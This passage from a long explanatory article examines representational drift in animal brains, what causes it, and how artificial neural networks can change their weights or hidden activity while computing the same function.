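where ρ is the correlation between two days, δ is the number of days between them, β is the correlation the curve gives at no separation, and τ is the time constant in days. A neuron that never drifts has an infinite τ. They repeated the analysis for an innate movement, the shake with which a wet rat dries itself, which the animals performed about 50 times a day.

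| Time constant τ | Striatum | Motor cortex |
|---|---|---|
| Lever press, median neuron | 87 days | 29 days |
| Lever press, extrapolated to long recordings | 103 days | 75 days |
| Shake, median neuron | 102 days | 75 days |

The 29-day figure for motor cortex suggests little stability. It is close to the 33 days that Peters and colleagues found across four areas of mouse cortex, although the two groups computed their correlations differently. Jensen and colleagues argue that short recordings exaggerate drift. Suppose a rat's motivation rises and falls over several days around a constant average. A curve of similarity fitted to a single week will keep falling when extended, but recordings a month apart will be about as similar as those a week apart. Neurons recorded for longer had longer time constants, which fits this explanation. The second row of the table extrapolates that trend.

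The extrapolated values still allow some change. With a time constant of 75 days, a correlation of 0.9 would fall to 0.60 in a month, compared with 0.32 for a time constant of 29 days. The long-term sample is also small, with only 25 neurons in the striatum and 24 in motor cortex tracked for two weeks or more. Jensen and colleagues compared the animals using 148 motor cortex neurons, 135 of which came from a single rat.

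Jensen and colleagues attribute much of the remaining drift to the rats' movements. The paths of the forelimbs shifted slowly over the weeks, even though the rats did equally well at the task. When the movements changed more than usual from one day to the next, the neurons' firing tended to change more too, with an average correlation of 0.30 in the striatum and 0.25 in motor cortex. The researchers then fitted a model of the relation between firing and movement to a single day of each neuron's data, and used it to generate artificial firing for every other day from the recorded movements. With the relation fixed in this way, the correlations were 0.38 in the striatum and 0.22 in motor cortex. So the real neurons followed the changes in movement about as closely as neurons with a fixed relation to movement would. This is good evidence that behaviour contributes to the drift, but the correlations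 don't measure how much of the drift it explains.

A neuron can be stably tuned to a behaviour without helping to produce it. Rats need their motor cortex to learn the lever sequence but not to perform it, and circuits further downstream generate the shake. Jensen and colleagues suggest that stable firing during the shake reflects the stability of the whole sensorimotor system, including feedback about the movement. The striatum is a better place than motor cortex to test a weights-based account of the lever press, because rats need it to perform the sequence.

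An earlier analysis of recordings from the same project, *Automated long-term recording and analysis of neural activity in behaving animals* (2017), found that a neuron's relation to movement differed considerably between eating, exploring and repetitive behaviour, but stayed stable for at least 20 days within each behaviour. An experimenter who pooled the behaviours could therefore mistake an increase in the time the rat spent eating for a change in tuning.

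### What sets the stable cases apart

The longest reported stability comes from vision. The Transmitter cites a 2014 study in which neurons that respond to faces in monkeys kept the same responses for up to a year. In 2022 Liberti and colleagues reported that even in the hippocampus, most neurons they imaged in freely flying bats kept their spatial tuning over days and weeks, and that much of the apparent change disappeared when they compared only flights along similar paths.

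Recordings from motor areas find stability most consistently. Driscoll and colleagues write in their review that drift has generally not appeared there, though they note exceptions. Studies of monkeys reaching for targets have long disagreed. According to the 2017 review *Variance and invariance of neuronal long-term representations*, some experiments found that individual neurons in motor cortex changed their preferred direction even when the reaches had become highly stereotyped, while other groups using a similar task found much less change. The review notes that measurement noise strongly affects estimates of preferred direction.

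One proposed explanation is that brain areas differ in how much change they can tolerate. Andrew Fink, who led the odour study in piriform cortex with Carl Schoonover, suggested to The Transmitter that evolution may have pushed the retina and the motor system towards less randomness. But the hippocampus has to form a new map whenever the animal enters a new place. Timothy O'Leary made a similar point about species, saying that a monkey may need a more stable representation of faces than a rodent does.

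The brain area can't be the whole explanation, because Peters and colleagues found drift in motor cortex at nearly the same rate as in three other areas. Their mice walked freely through a maze, and they grouped activity by the mouse's position, while Jensen and colleagues aligned activity to a rigid sequence of paw movements, to within milliseconds. The species and recording methods also differed, so the comparison can't isolate the cause. But the finches, rats and bats all repeated very similar movements, which makes unmeasured behaviour a serious candidate for explaining some of the drift seen elsewhere.

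### Mistaken cells and damaged tissue

If an experimenter mistakes one neuron for its neighbour, a stable population will appear to drift. This may have happened in HVC, where a 2016 study using a small microscope mounted on the bird's head found large changes within five days. Katlowitz and colleagues argue that such microscopes make it easy to confuse cells between sessions. They used a two-photon microscope, which makes only a thin layer of tissue glow at a time, so cells above and below don't blur the image. They also compared each neuron's surroundings across sessions and discarded observations in which the neuron was out of focus or the surroundings didn't match.

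Better microscopes haven't eliminated all findings of drift, though. Driscoll, Pettit and colleagues also identified neurons by their shape in two-photon images and checked each one by eye, and they still found drift in parietal cortex. Misidentified neurons or a slipped electrode also can't explain why the speed of drift depends on the stimulus, as it did for odours in piriform cortex and for films and gratings in visual cortex.

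The same argument counts against tissue damage as an explanation. Damage is a reasonable worry because experimenters push electrodes into the brain, replace part of the skull with a window, or make neurons produce a foreign protein for months. Driscoll and colleagues add that electrodes and microscopes should damage tissue at different rates, yet both methods have revealed drift at similar speeds. The speed is also often constant over weeks, whereas the effects of surgery should be greatest soon after it.

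### Running and arousal

A mouse that is alert or running has different brain activity from one that is resting, even if both see the same film. Sadeh and Clopath (2022), in *Contribution of behavioural variability to representational drift*, tested whether such differences could be mistaken for drift. They reanalysed public electrode recordings that Deitch and colleagues had used. In each session, the mouse watched a 30-second film repeatedly in two blocks more than an hour apart, while instruments measured its running speed and the size of its pupils, which widen with arousal.

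Sadeh and Clopath correlated the population's activity between each pair of showings of the film and compared the result with the change in pupil size. Activity was less similar when pupil size had changed more. Activity stayed fairly stable in mice whose behaviour hardly differed between the two blocks, and it drifted most in the mice whose pupil size changed most. If time were the main cause, drift should have been similar in all the mice. The relation was weaker in a second dataset, in which the blocks were longer and the mice had more time to change their behaviour within a block.

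Arousal could have this effect in two obvious ways. It could multiply the response to the film, so that a neuron's activity is *gS* + *N*, where *S* is its response to the film, *g* is a factor set by arousal and *N* is noise. Or it could add a separate contribution *B*, so that the activity is *S* + *B* + *N*. If arousal multiplies the response, neurons that respond reliably to the film should also depend most on arousal. Sadeh and Clopath found no such relation, which favours the additive version.

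Suppose a neuron fires 5 pulses per second in response to a scene in the film and 3 more when the mouse is alert. It fires 8 when the alert mouse sees the scene, and 5 when the mouse sees it again an hour later while drowsy. An experimenter who tracks the film but not arousal will conclude that the neuron's response has weakened, although its relation to the film and to arousal has not changed. Alertness would add the same 3 pulses per second with a blank screen, so arousal could also contribute to the changes in overall activity that Deitch and colleagues attributed to excitability.

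Sadeh and Clopath conclude that behaviour accounts for "a significant fraction" of what others might call drift in these recordings. This weakens the evidence for drift within a session more than the evidence for drift over weeks. Arousal goes up and down, so behaviour could explain change that accumulates over weeks only if some aspect of it also drifted.

### Where the animal looks

Gaze is one aspect of behaviour that can change between sessions. As participants in Yuan and colleagues' experiment became familiar with a picture, they concentrated on fewer parts of it, and the parts they favoured shifted from session to session. The researchers had no recordings from the participants' brains, so they used an artificial network, CORnet-S, to estimate how these shifts might affect neural activity. CORnet-S recognises objects in images, and its four main modules correspond loosely to successive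 stages of the primate visual system, beginning with V1.

For each session, they darkened the parts of each picture that the participant had looked at the least, to a fifth of their original brightness. They then fed each session's version to the network without changing its weights, and measured how far apart the resulting patterns of activity were. In all four modules, the distance grew with the number of sessions between two viewings. When they shuffled each participant's fixations across sessions, the trend disappeared.

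The simulation shows how activity can appear to drift in a network whose weights are fixed. An explanation of CORnet-S based on its weights would be equally correct for every session.

However, the number of sessions between two viewings explained only about 0.1% of the variation in how much gaze differed, because gaze varied so much for other reasons. The experiment included no neural recordings, so it can't show what share of real drift comes from gaze. Mice also see differently from people, since they lack a fovea (the small central region of the retina with the sharpest vision) and can move each eye independently.

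In mice, the gaze hypothesis could at least explain why responses to films drift more than responses to gratings, since a film offers more places to look. Yuan and colleagues note that the mouse studies either left gaze out of their analyses or used only the average pupil position for each session, which would miss such changes. Tracking the eyes in detail during an experiment like Marks and Goard's would test the hypothesis directly.

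### Drift under tighter control

Another way to test these explanations is to control the animal's experience more strictly and see whether drift persists. Climer and colleagues did this for the hippocampus in the 2025 *Nature* study mentioned at the beginning, by groups at Northwestern and Illinois. They kept more than one kind of sensory input constant for the mice, and the place cells still drifted.

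Unnoticed changes in the surroundings, which had been a plausible cause of drift in ordinary rooms and mazes, don't easily explain this result. The mouse itself may still have changed, since an animal can attend to different things in the same place. Matching the flight paths removed most of the apparent drift in the bats, but matching both the path and the surroundings didn't remove it in the mice. Perhaps the species differ, or perhaps a bat on a practised flight varies less than a mouse on a treadmill or track in ways that nobody measures.

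Experimenters can also measure behaviour in detail and remove its influence afterwards. Driscoll and colleagues modelled each neuron's activity in the parietal recordings as a function of many measured variables. They reported that the passage of time predicted a neuron's activity over weeks better than the behavioural variables did. They accept that no list of variables can completely rule out a behavioural explanation. But to explain the drift, an unmeasured behaviour would have to change steadily for weeks, alter the activity of most of the tuned neurons and leave performance in the maze unaffected.

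These results suggest that behaviour inflates many estimates of drift, perhaps greatly in motor areas and within single sessions, but doesn't account for all of the drift in the hippocampus and parietal cortex. Nobody has yet settled how much of the drift in a single long recording is due to behaviour and how much is due to changes in the brain.

### Where opinion stands

Neuroscientists' views shifted in the same direction at the meeting where David Leopold complained about the term, held in April 2023 at the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia. Attendees voted on possible explanations of drift before the talks. The Transmitter reports that five of the roughly 100 attendees voted that drift was largely a measurement artefact or a result of weak statistics and poor analysis. By the end of the four days, nobody definitely held either view.

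The conference, *Causes and Implications of Representational Drift*, included people who had found stability as well as people who had found drift. Janelia's page lists Laura Driscoll, Yaniv Ziv and Michael Goard among the invited participants, but also Bence Ölveczky, a senior member of the group that recorded from the rats. Still, people who attend a conference on drift are more likely than their colleagues to think it real, and there were few sceptics to begin with. People who agree that drift isn't wholly an artefact can also disagree about how large it is, and the votes on its causes were scattered.

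The disagreement about single neurons has continued since the meeting. *Long-term neuron tracking reveals balance of stability and plasticity in functional properties*, published in June 2026, describes it as unresolved whether individual neurons keep stable firing patterns across sessions.

Leopold also doubted that anyone should expect a neuron to respond identically for weeks, since the brain's job is to adapt, and it does so in different ways even without formal learning. He argued that a single name for every departure from perfect constancy doesn't explain much. The recordings support him at least in that the rate of drift measured in mouse hippocampus is a poor guide to the rate in finch HVC. An explanation based on weights may hold in one and be out of date within weeks in the other.

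## Experiments on what causes drift in the brain

Drift threatens an explanation by weights most directly if the synapses change along with the activity. Experimenters can partly check whether they do by imaging dendritic spines, which hold more than 90% of the brain's excitatory synapses according to the 2014 review *Spatiotemporal dynamics of dendritic spines in the living brain*. They can find the same spine again under a microscope weeks later, and they can roughly estimate a synapse's weight from the spine's size, since larger spine heads go with stronger synapses.

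### How fast spines come and go

In 2015, Attardo and colleagues imaged spines in the CA1 region of live mice and estimated that they last one to two weeks on average. Later measurements vary greatly with the microscope. In conventional two-photon imaging, only a small percentage of CA1 spines appeared or disappeared over four days, according to the review *Multiphoton imaging of hippocampal neural circuits*. *Chronic 2P-STED imaging reveals high turnover of dendritic spines in the hippocampus* used a sharper method and reported twice as many spines and a turnover of about 40% in four days. CA1 spines are crowded and have short necks, so a conventional microscope can blur two neighbours into one, and the loss of either may go unnoticed.

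If 40% of the spines vanished every four days, and all were equally likely to vanish, only about 3% of the originals would remain after four weeks (0.6⁷ ≈ 0.03). But some synapses may well last longer than others. *Learning reorganizes dendritic and stabilizes axon initial segment inhibitory synapses in CA1* reports the volumes of 871 CA1 spines over 13 days. The ranking of each neuron's spines by size stayed moderately consistent, so part of the pattern of strong and weak synapses survived.

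Spines last longer in the visual cortex than in CA1. Bauer, Lewin and colleagues note in *Sensory experience steers representational drift in mouse visual cortex* that most spines in V1 persist for many weeks. They add that researchers disagree about how much the connections there change under ordinary conditions, and how much this affects the neurons' responses. Orientation tuning in V1 also drifts less than place tuning in CA1, as expected if synaptic turnover caused drift, but the two areas differ in many other ways.

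Some of the turnover happens without neural activity. *Statistical learning and representational drift* (Eppler, Kaschube and Rumpel, 2025) attributes it to proteins wearing out and receptors moving in and out of the synapse at random. The review gives no exact share for these random changes, but it cites theoretical work suggesting that they are at least as large as the changes due to learning. Theorists often model the random changes as noise added to a network's weight updates.

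A neuron can replace synapses without changing its tuning, as long as the new inputs resemble the old ones. Bauer and colleagues cite a study of the mouse cortex that receives touch signals from the whiskers, where each patch mainly serves one whisker. Neurons tuned to their patch's main whisker were more stable than neurons tuned to a neighbouring whisker, perhaps because most of the axons within reach carry signals from the main one. Mouse V1 has no comparable patches for orientation. A neuron there that replaced its synapses at random would pick up inputs that prefer many different orientations, so its own preference should drift unless something corrects it.

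### Time or experience

The animal's experience might provide that correction, or it might cause drift through learning. This is hard to test in most recordings because time and experience increase together. For example, a mouse that runs a maze daily has had about thirty sessions after a month.

Geva, Deitch and colleagues (2023), in *Time and experience differentially affect distinct aspects of hippocampal representational drift*, separated the effects of time and experience by imaging CA1 over several weeks while mice explored two familiar environments at different intervals. An earlier conference abstract, *Differential effects of time and experience on hippocampal representational drift* (Geva, 2022), gives the intervals as two and four days. At those intervals, a mouse would visit one environment six times in twelve days and the other three times. If drift depended only on time, the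 maps of both environments should change equally over the twelve days. If it depended only on experience, the map of the more visited environment should change as much in six days as the map of the less visited one did in twelve.

Geva and colleagues found that the cells' overall activity rates changed with the passage of time, while their spatial tuning changed with experience. The rate changes were shared between the two environments, whereas the tuning changes were specific to one. The changes in tuning were largely independent of the changes in rate.

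Khatib, Ratzon and colleagues (2022), in *Experience, not time, determines representational drift in the hippocampus*, studied changes within a single day in mice that spent different amounts of time on two similar, familiar tracks. The longer the mice spent on a track, the more its representation in CA1 drifted, regardless of the total time that had passed. With experience, the number of place cells also fell and the activity carried more information about position. Because these changes went in a particular direction, the mice may still have been refining their maps of the tracks.

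The two studies' results may be compatible, even though their titles seem to conflict about the role of time, because a day may be too short for the slow changes in rate to show. Lee and Brandon (2023) treat the results as complementary in their commentary on both studies, *Time and experience are independent determinants of representational drift in CA1*. They also point out that both designs are limited because a mouse that explores for longer varies its behaviour more. Both groups found that the several aspects of behaviour they checked didn't explain the effect of experience, but no experiment can give an animal more active experience without also giving it more opportunity to behave differently.

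Results from other brain areas don't follow the same pattern. *A persistent prefrontal reference frame across time and task rules* reports that, in mice that had already mastered a task, tuning in the prefrontal cortex changed as much between the first and last of seven daily sessions as it did over a week in which the mice never saw the apparatus. This suggests that the drift there depends on time rather than experience. In the piriform cortex, daily exposure to an odour slowed the drift in responses to that odour.

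Learning about something else doesn't necessarily speed up drift either, although one might expect it to if the same synapses store many memories. Elyasaf, Rubin and Ziv found in *Novel off-context experience constrains hippocampal representational drift* that new experience in another environment reduced drift in the representation of a familiar one. Eppler and colleagues describe a model by Devalle and others that could reconcile some of these findings. In this model, repeating a stimulus can speed up or slow down drift, depending on how much the network has learned about other stimuli in between.

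Some of the drift in CA1 may also come from other brain areas. In *The dentate gyrus controls hippocampal representational drift*, GoodSmith, Madar and colleagues (2025) inhibited cells in the dentate gyrus, which is upstream of CA1, while mice repeatedly visited familiar virtual environments. This markedly reduced drift in CA1. The inhibition could have worked by keeping the input to CA1 more constant or by limiting changes at CA1's own synapses, so the result doesn't show where the change occurs. However, it makes it unlikely that CA1 drifts only because its own synapses decay at random.

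### Goggles that give drift a direction

Bauer and colleagues changed what mice experienced rather than how often they experienced it. They first measured ordinary drift in six mice, which saw moving gratings in six orientations on 12 to 15 days over a month. The preferred orientations of V1 neurons correlated at 0.97 between recordings a day apart and 0.80 between recordings twenty days apart. The median drift was only about 0.3° per day, or 6° in twenty days. Marks and Goard counted a shift to an adjacent orientation as no change, so they would have missed most drift of this size. Running had too small an effect on preferred orientation to explain the drift.

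Other mice then wore goggles with cylindrical lenses, which left only one orientation in what they saw. After 28 days, the preferred orientations of neurons in seven mice had shifted towards that orientation, more than in mice that wore goggles for a week.

This could have happened because neurons already tuned to the remaining orientation drifted less than the rest, or because all the neurons drifted as much as usual but mostly in one direction. Bauer and colleagues tested this with the 414 neurons that were tuned both before and after. When they shuffled the sizes of the shifts among these neurons but kept each neuron's direction, the overall movement towards the experienced orientation hardly changed. It disappeared when they shuffled the directions and kept the sizes. So experience had set the direction of the drift without noticeably changing its size. Three weeks after the goggles came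 off, the original distribution of preferences had largely returned.

Under the definition used here, the change under the goggles is not strictly drift, because conditions changed. Bauer and colleagues call it drift because they suspect that the same synaptic processes cause both. They tested this idea in a simulated network whose weights change according to

Δ*w* = ρ(*w*)(*kH* + ξ).

Here *H* is Hebbian learning, which strengthens a synapse when the two neurons it connects are active together, and *k* sets the strength of this learning. The term ξ is random change that doesn't depend on activity. The factor ρ(*w*) makes strong synapses change more than weak ones, as experiments on spine size have found.

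With all orientations present, the random term made preferences drift and the Hebbian term limited that drift, so removing the Hebbian term increased it. With a single orientation present, the Hebbian term shifted preferences towards that orientation. The simulation matched the mice best when the random changes were larger than the Hebbian ones. But the simulated network had not fully recovered after 1,000 days, whereas the mice largely recovered in 21. Bauer and colleagues suggest that some synapses in real mice may hardly change and could guide the others back.

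Jeon and colleagues found the opposite effect of experience, with preferred orientations changing more over about eight days of normal vision than over the next eight days in the dark. Bauer and colleagues reply that responses tend to weaken over the first few sessions with a stimulus, which could have inflated the change in the first period. They accept that darkness might also trigger processes that their model leaves out.

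### Drift with the synapses held fixed

The goggles experiment recorded activity, and only the simulation involved weights. The fixed-weight networks of Haimerl and Machens show why this matters. Such a network has to track an input *x* with its readout *y*. In the smallest version, *x* and *y* are points on a plane, and each of six neurons has an arrow *D*ₙ that points in a fixed direction, 60° from the next. These arrows determine all the weights. Leaving out noise, the voltage of neuron *n* is

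*V*ₙ = *D*ₙ · (*x* − *y*),

which is the part of the readout's error that lies along the neuron's arrow. When the voltage reaches a threshold *T*ₙ, the neuron fires and moves *y* along the arrow, closer to *x*. This also reduces the error that neurons with similar arrows respond to, so each pulse inhibits the neuron's neighbours. Between pulses *y* leaks back towards zero, so the neurons have to keep firing.

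Excitability affects only the threshold. Suppose the neuron whose arrow points to 60° becomes less excitable, and its threshold rises. It then fires less, so it inhibits its neighbours at 0° and 120° less. When the input points near 60°, the neighbours fire in its place, and their strongest responses shift towards 60°. An experimenter would see one neuron's response weaken and two others change their tuning, although no synapse has changed.

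The readout becomes less accurate, but in a large population the loss is small. If all thresholds equal *T*, the error in the 60° direction can't exceed *T*. If the neuron at 60° falls silent, the error can grow until the neighbouring neurons, 60° away on either side, respond. They respond when the error times cos 60° reaches *T*, so the limit doubles to 2*T*. If the neighbours were only 10° away, the limit would be *T*/cos 10°, which is about 1.5% above *T*.

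Haimerl and Machens then simulated 2,592 neurons that encode small images, and added random noise to every threshold from one simulated day to the next. They compared the results with published recordings:

| Sign of drift | Recording used for comparison | Result with fixed weights |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons start or stop taking part | Mouse parietal cortex | Similar percentages after 1, 10 and 20 days |
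| Preferred orientation shifts | Mouse visual cortex | Similar gradual growth |
| Population activity becomes less alike | Mouse piriform cortex | Similar fall in correlation |
| A decoder fitted on one day gets worse | Mouse auditory cortex | Similar substantial drop |
| Spread of changes in preferred direction | Monkey motor cortex | Similar shape, but too many neurons with almost no change |

The model doesn't predict how fast drift should be. Haimerl and Machens matched simulated time to real time separately for different comparisons, using anywhere from one simulation step per two days to ten steps per day. The comparisons therefore show that changing excitability can produce the right kinds of change, but it remains open whether excitability in these brain areas varies enough and at the right speed.

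Fixed weights also limit how far a neuron's tuning can move, so the model can't make a neuron reverse its preference. When Haimerl and Machens instead let the weights of a small network change through noisy Hebbian learning, preferences moved without limit. This suggests a way to test which one is varying in the brain. If only excitability varies, changes in preferred direction should stay clustered around zero however long the recording lasts, whereas if the weights drift, the changes should spread until all sizes are equally common.

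That test needs long recordings because, even when the weights drift, the changes cluster around zero at first. It may not be practical in mouse V1. If orientation changes were spread evenly between −90° and 90°, their median size would be 45°. Neurons drifting steadily in one direction at 0.3° per day would take 150 days to change by that much. In a random walk, distance grows only with the square root of time, so going from 6° to 45° would take roughly three years, longer than most mice live.

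The findings of Geva and colleagues fit the suggestion by Deitch and colleagues that a cell's excitability governs its rate and its synapses govern its tuning. A cell that becomes easier to excite should be more active in every environment, whereas learning can affect one environment at a time. The goggles result also seems to favour synapses, but it isn't conclusive. In the model, if weeks of seeing a single orientation made the neurons that prefer it less excitable, their neighbours would shift towards that orientation even if no weights changed.

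Both causes may also operate together. In the model from *Drift of neural ensembles driven by slow fluctuations of intrinsic excitability*, neurons that happen to be excitable when a memory is reactivated fire along with the neurons that already store it, and so join them. Haimerl and Machens note that excitability in this model causes drift by changing the weights. So finding that excitability fluctuates would not show that the synapses stay fixed.

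So synaptic weights alone may not determine the representation in a brain. Even a complete list of the weights in the six-neuron network isn't enough to work out which neuron responds most strongly to an input at 60°, because that also depends on the thresholds. For the same reason, a changed representation doesn't prove that any weight has changed. Some explanations by weights can therefore remain true while the representation drifts. For example, a pulse from a certain neuron moves the readout towards 60° on every simulated day, even when that neuron's neighbours contribute most to the readout.

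## Why a network can change inside and compute the same thing

Haimerl and Machens showed that activity can drift while every weight stays fixed. In other networks, the weights can change, and the hidden activity with them, without affecting the output. The simplest example is a network with two layers of weights and no thresholds.

Such a network multiplies its input *x* by a matrix of weights *W*₁ to get the hidden activity *h* = *W*₁*x*, then multiplies that by *W*₂ to get the output *y* = *W*₂*W*₁*x*. Let *A* be any invertible matrix, meaning one whose effect another matrix, *A*⁻¹, can undo. Replace *W*₁ by *AW*₁ and *W*₂ by *W*₂*A*⁻¹. The output becomes

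*W*₂*A*⁻¹*AW*₁*x* = *W*₂*W*₁*x*,

because *A*⁻¹ cancels *A*. The second layer undoes whatever *A* does to the hidden activity.

Suppose there are two inputs, two hidden units and one output. At first *W*₁ is the identity matrix, so the hidden units copy the inputs, and *W*₂ is (1, 1), so the output is *x*₁ + *x*₂. Now let *A* be a quarter turn. The rows of *W*₁ become (0, −1) and (1, 0), and *W*₂ becomes (−1, 1). The hidden activity is now (−*x*₂, *x*₁), and the output is (−1)(−*x*₂) + *x*₁, which is still *x*₁ + *x*₂.

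In a weights-based account of the first network, unit 1 carries *x*₁ and adds it to the output with a weight of 1. That description does not fit the second network, where unit 1 carries −*x*₂ and has a weight of −1. The old readout, (1, 1), also fails when applied to the new hidden activity. It gives *x*₁ − *x*₂, which is right for the input (1, 0) but returns −1 instead of 1 for the input (0, 1).

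*A* can be a shear instead of a rotation. If its rows are (1, 1) and (0, 1), the hidden activity becomes (*x*₁ + *x*₂, *x*₂) and *W*₂ becomes (1, 0). Ablating unit 2 in the original network removes *x*₂ from the sum. The same ablation in the sheared network has no effect, because the output doesn't use that unit. So an ablation result may apply only to one of many sets of weights that compute the same function.

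A network's solution manifold is the set of all weight settings at which it performs its task equally well, and it is usually a smooth surface of many dimensions. For a linear network with one unit per layer, two weights and the task of returning its input, the manifold is the curve *w*₁*w*₂ = 1, which includes the pairs (1, 1), (2, 0.5) and (10, 0.1). With 100 inputs and 100 hidden units, the first layer's weights can be any invertible 100 × 100 matrix as long as the second layer's weights are its inverse, so 10,000 entries can vary.

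Biological circuits also seem able to compute the same thing with different parameters. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) cites *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters* (Prinz, Bucher and Marder, 2004), in which biophysical models with considerably different parameters behaved almost identically. That study compared separate model networks, whereas drift requires a single network to move from one solution to another while it remains in use.

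### What survives a rotation

Whether an experimenter would notice such a change depends on the measure. Rotations and reflections preserve the table of similarities between the patterns for different stimuli, measured by the dot product (the sum of the products of two patterns' matching entries). Conversely, Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026) show in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* that if the table is unchanged for all possible stimuli, the two representations can differ only by a rotation or reflection.

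Centered kernel alignment (CKA) scores how well two such tables match, with 1 as a perfect match. Its common linear version also gives the same score if all the activity is uniformly rescaled. But *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) notes that some invertible linear changes alter this score, whereas none alter the score from canonical correlation analysis (CCA). CCA finds weighted sums of one set of units that correlate with weighted sums of the other set. A variant, SVCCA, first discards directions in which activity varies little. According to *The Geometry of Updates* (2026), rotation and uniform rescaling don't change the SVCCA score, but other invertible changes can, because they can alter which directions are discarded.

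The two-unit network shows the difference. The CKA and CCA values below assume that *x*₁ and *x*₂ vary independently and by the same amount.

| Compared with the original network | Quarter turn | Shear |
|---|---|---|
| Output of the old readout (1, 1) | *x*₁ − *x*₂ | *x*₁ + 2*x*₂ |
| Dot product of the patterns for (1, 0) and (0, 1), originally 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Linear CKA | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| CCA | 1.00 | 1.00 |
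| Readout refitted to the new activity | Exact | Exact |

A measure that ignores more changes isn't always better. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) reports that CKA found consistent relations between the layers of image networks trained from different random starting weights, while CCA and SVCCA did not. Using several measures together helps when studying drift. If CKA falls while CCA stays at 1, the representation has changed by an invertible linear map that is more than a rotation.

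### Units that cut off negative values

Most artificial networks have less freedom than this, because their units are nonlinear. One common type is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which turns negative values into zero. If the two hidden units are ReLUs, the quarter turn changes what the network computes. For the input (0, 1), unit 1 now receives −1 and outputs 0, unit 2 also outputs 0, and the network returns 0 instead of 1.

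*Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) describes two changes that always preserve the output of a ReLU network. One is to reorder the units in a hidden layer along with their connections. The other is to multiply a unit's incoming weights by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number. For a layer of *d* units, *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) counts *d* scale factors that can vary continuously and *d*! possible orderings. A layer of 100 units therefore has 100 continuous factors, compared with the 10,000 entries of *A*.

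Neither rescaling nor reordering units could produce much of the drift seen in animals. Rescaling changes how strongly a unit responds but not which inputs it responds to. Reordering swaps the units' entire roles at once, and a network partway between two orderings generally computes something else.

Some ReLU networks can change their weights in ways beyond these two and still compute the same function. *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) proves that, for suitable layer sizes, a substantial set of weight settings allows only the two changes. Its experiments on randomly initialised networks suggest that settings with only these two become less common as networks get deeper, but more common as the number of inputs and the width of the layers grow together.

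Redundant units give a network the most freedom to change without affecting its output. Suppose unit A does a job with an outgoing weight of 1, and a spare unit B has an outgoing weight of 0. B's incoming weights can change in any way without affecting the output, so they may come to match A's. A's outgoing weight can then fall gradually to 0 while B's rises to 1, keeping their sum at 1. The output stays exactly the same throughout, but B now does the whole job and A's incoming weights are free to change.

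Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, analysed such changes in networks with one hidden layer. Each ReLU has a boundary in the space of inputs, where it switches between silent and active. The boundary leaves a bend in the network's function unless the units that share it cancel each other out. They prove that whatever combination of these output-preserving changes the network goes through, at least one unit must keep each boundary that leaves a bend, though which unit it is can change. They don't claim that their list of such changes is complete.

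Spare units can also change the similarity table by adding activity that the output doesn't use. Theiss and colleagues show that the range of possible tables grows with the network's width. For ten inputs in general position (typical when each input has many dimensions), 44 units beyond the minimum are enough to make the table correlate almost perfectly, positively or negatively, with any chosen pattern of similarities, without changing the network's function.

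Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth found a similar effect without silent spare units. Two ReLUs with opposite preferences can act as one linear unit, because ReLU(*z*) − ReLU(−*z*) = *z*. Four units whose preferred directions are 90° apart therefore regain the freedom to rotate those directions. But turning the preferred directions doesn't rotate the pattern of activity. If the units prefer 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) activate different units, and the dot product of their activity patterns is 0. If all four preferences turn by 45°, the two inputs share an active unit and the dot product is 0.5. In both cases, an adjusted readout can recover the input exactly.

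In their simulations, the similarity table drifted during continued training. The effect should nearly vanish with many evenly spaced units, since their formula gives a range of 0.5 for four units but only about 0.004 for 40. However, noisy training sometimes made 15 units line up in only four directions, which brought the effect back. A changed similarity table therefore does not by itself show that a network computes something different.

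### Which solutions fix the representation

Braun and colleagues worked out all the solutions of the two-layer linear network and divided them into classes. The broadest class contains every pair of weight matrices that fits the training data as well as possible. A narrower class also requires the overall map *W*₂*W*₁ to be as small as possible, measured by the sum of its squared entries. Both classes allow almost any hidden activity. For example, they trained a network on 16 items arranged in a hierarchy and found weights for which the hidden activity, when plotted, formed the shape of an elephant.

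In two other classes, the training data completely determine the similarity table, which records how similar the hidden patterns are for any two training items. The weights in one class minimise the total squared hidden activity plus the squared readout weights, while those in the other minimise the sum of all squared weights. The hidden patterns can still be rotated or reflected, so no class determines what a single unit does.

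To see how this affects a decoder, Braun and colleagues moved small networks, each with 6 inputs, 16 hidden units and 2 outputs, randomly along the solution manifold for 100 steps. For the broader classes, each step added noise to the weights and then trained the network back to a solution. For the minimum-norm classes, each step changed the rotation directly. A linear decoder fitted to the initial hidden activity and then left unchanged quickly became inaccurate, even though each network's own output remained correct. Fixing the similarity table doesn't prevent this, because a rotation is enough to make an old decoder inaccurate. Braun and colleagues imposed the random steps themselves, so the simulation doesn't show that ordinary learning would produce them.

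Noise in the weights could favour the solutions with a fixed table. In the network with one unit per layer, *w*₁*w*₂ has to equal 1. If both weights are 1, adding 0.1 to either raises the output by 10%. If they are 10 and 0.1, adding 0.1 to the second doubles the output. Independent noise of variance σ² in the two weights adds an average squared error of about σ²(*w*₁² + *w*₂²) for an input of 1, which is lowest when the weights are equal in size. Braun and colleagues prove that, for larger networks and suitably scaled noise, the solutions most robust to noise in the weights are exactly those that minimise hidden activity and readout weights together. Neither robustness to noisy inputs nor good performance on new data fixes the table.

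Synapses are noisy, so robustness to noise may be one reason why similarities between activity patterns stay stable in the recordings by Deitch and colleagues and by Peters and colleagues. This explanation is tentative because a brain need not have found the most robust solution. For ReLU networks, Theiss and colleagues show that minimising the squared weights can also single out one similarity table, but only under certain conditions.

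### Why training keeps moving the weights

A solution manifold makes drift possible, but a network moves along it only if something changes its weights. In artificial networks, training can do this. Stochastic gradient descent updates the weights after each example or small batch, in the direction that most reduces the error on that example or batch. Once the network has learned the task, these updates cancel out on average, but each one still moves the weights a little.

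When an update moves the weights off the manifold, the average error increases, so later updates tend to reverse the move. Nothing reverses a move along the manifold, because it leaves the average error unchanged.

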